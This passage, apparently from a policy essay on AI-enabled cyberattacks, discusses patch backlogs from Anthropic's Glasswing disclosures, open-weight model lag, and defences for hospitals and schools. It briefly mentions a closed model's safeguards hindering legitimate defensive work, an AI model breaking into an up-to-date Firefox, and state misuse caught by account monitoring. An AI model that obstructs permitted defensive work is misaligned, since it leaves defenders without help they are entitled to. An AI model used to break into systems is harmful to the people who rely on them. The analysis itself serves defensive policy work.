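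Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier set out a broader version of the idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability, given how far it has already spread. A society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. In the invoice fraud, a bank that refuses to open accounts in false names helps avoid the crime, the clerk's phone call defends against it, and reversing the payment remedies it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle of assessing risks, developing responses and carrying them out.

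For software flaws, the buffer is long enough only if

*t*(find) + *t*(fix) + *t*(install) < *L*

where *L* is the open-weight lag and the other terms are the times needed to find a flaw, write a fix and install it. Suppose the lag is 150 days and defenders need 30 days to find a flaw and 45 to fix it. That leaves 75 days for installation. A browser that updates itself will easily make it, but a hospital that takes 180 days to test and install the update will be exposed for 105. A longer delay at the frontier would help the hospital, and so would a faster way to test updates.

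Toner admits that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard to make, especially if several new threats arrive at once. Governments can also waste that time. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

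### How fast defenders repair flaws

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, provides the best public figures on how well they used the time. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first public totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

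| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Flaws patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if nobody reported any more.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower figure from VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 and the 629 both come from Anthropic. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number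 is the better measure of repairs.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also criticises Anthropic for adding nearly 12,000 findings in two months while the number marked fixed rose by 15. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has yet checked or reported to them. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has an interest in the argument, as Anthropic does in the success of its programme.

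Some of the reported flaws may not need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that these may include false alarms. VulnCheck tallied the outcomes of 34 such reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19, rated six as minor and not yet assessed nine. Outside security firms had checked the other 1,862 reports. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that checked group, they would cover only about a third of it.

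People are the bottleneck in both reviewing and fixing software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives an earlier total of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff and contractors had reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to understand each report and change the code safely. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that checks every flaw before reporting it and includes proof, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The quality of reports may therefore matter more than their number, though those projects may also have been easier to repair.

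The public figures leave out repairs by companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, which use Mythos on their own software and fix flaws without listing them. Defenders have therefore repaired more than the 629. But Anthropic points out that many users may not have installed a patch that a maintainer has released.

Anthropic now doubts that a flaw will stay secret for long, because it thinks a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers get before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which may support Anthropic's reasoning, although some of the rise could come from Anthropic updating its records. The shorter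 deadlines put more pressure on volunteer maintainers, so Anthropic promises to include a patch where it can and to agree on a pace with them before sending many reports.

Both deadlines fit easily within AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months. But some serious flaws have already passed the old 90-day limit, and Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure can't always be fixed within 45 days. Installing fixes takes longer still. Anthropic's summary of its research on known flaws attributes much of the real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. The Firefox experiment showed that publishing a fix can even help attackers.

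For many programs, the lag is long enough to write a fix but too short for every user to install it. More AI searches alone will not close that gap, and they may widen it unless the models also help to write, test and install fixes.

### Open models in defenders' hands

The case for open-weight models as defensive tools rests partly on Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, after a closed model's safeguards had hindered its work. *When guardrails go wrong* presents this as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told TechCrunch that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company distributes open models, so it would benefit if people agreed.

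The June withdrawal gives defenders a second reason to use open-weight models, one that doesn't depend on safeguards. A defender who relies on a closed model can lose it overnight because of a decision in another country, but nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own frontier developers keep open-weight models as partial insurance and negotiate guaranteed access to closed ones. Defenders can also use open-weight models to examine confidential code or patient records without sending them to another company.

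Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI replied that Delangue's claim was overstated. He said a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. Hospitals have to check that an update won't disrupt a scanner or a ventilator, and they may depend on the machine's manufacturer to supply the update. A school may have nobody who could run GLM-5.2, let alone act on the flaws it found.

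Delangue and Papadatos are describing different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who could start using a new model within hours. Hospitals and schools will mostly benefit later, when their suppliers use such models to improve their products. Attackers don't have to wait for a supplier. An open-weight release therefore probably helps skilled defenders and attackers immediately, and helps the least prepared organisations last.

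This favours giving defenders access before publishing the weights, with enough time for suppliers to pass on fixes, but not keeping the weights closed for ever. Once attackers have an equally good model, restricting the older one mainly inconveniences defenders.

### Basic security for small organisations

Uren thinks that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos on their desktop computer. He would put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into the security of government offices and companies. Saxe likewise argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that policy has to do more than keep frontier models from attackers.

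The evidence for basic security is stronger than the evidence for any control on models. Woodward and Rogoyski find that AI-run attacks have so far used familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They conclude that AI "does not yet create access" where basic security is sound. Consistent with this, some companies resisted Lapsus$ with stronger login checks, and the FortiGate attacker usually gave up on well-protected targets. These measures work against a person, a script or an AI agent, whichever model the agent uses.

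In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 broke into up-to-date versions of the browser, so even a user who had installed every available update would still have been exposed. Organisations can reduce that danger by removing features they don't use, along with any undiscovered flaws in them. This shrinks the attack surface, which is the parts of a system that an outsider can reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports on Anthropic's use of Claude for this in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called reducing the attack surface "the one thing that reliably works".

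A small organisation can start with the same idea. A school that doesn't need remote access to its office computers can switch it off, and a clinic can replace codes sent by text message with physical security keys. Neither has to know anything about AI. These changes mainly take staff time, which small organisations lack most, so advice alone won't achieve much. It would help more if suppliers sold products that update themselves and have no shared default password. Manufacturers could have prevented much of Mirai's spread this way.

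Some attacks will succeed anyway, and the harm they do then depends on how well victims can recover. A hospital with recent backups that the attacker can't reach may lose a day's work, while one without them may face weeks of disruption or pay a ransom. Biological attacks call for other preparations, such as disease monitoring, protective equipment and factories that can quickly make vaccines, which would also help in a natural epidemic. Recovery also requires spare staff, and in autumn 2026 some of the firms that help victims of cyberattacks had none.

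### If every attacker were well resourced

If every attacker were a state or a rich organisation, targets would still need security and preparations for recovery, and both would have to be much stronger. Updates and security keys stop attackers who are looking for an easy way in, but an intelligence agency with a year to work can find an unknown flaw or recruit an employee. Guarding a closed model's weights would also matter more, because a larger share of attackers could steal them.

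If only well-resourced actors could cause serious harm, most controls on access to AI would lose much of their purpose. A state with its own virologists doesn't need a chatbot to explain how to grow a virus, and it can make its own DNA and buy its own computers. Refusals aimed at novices, checks by hosting companies and screening of DNA orders are useful mainly against attackers with fewer resources. Monitoring accounts would still have some value, since Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using an ordinary commercial model in 2025. Delaying the release of weights might also slow a state's staff somewhat.

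The best way to spend a security budget also depends on who the likely attackers are. A rural hospital can afford to keep out most criminals, particularly with federal help. It could hardly keep out a determined state, so if states were the only danger, it might do better to spend the money preparing to work without computers for a week.
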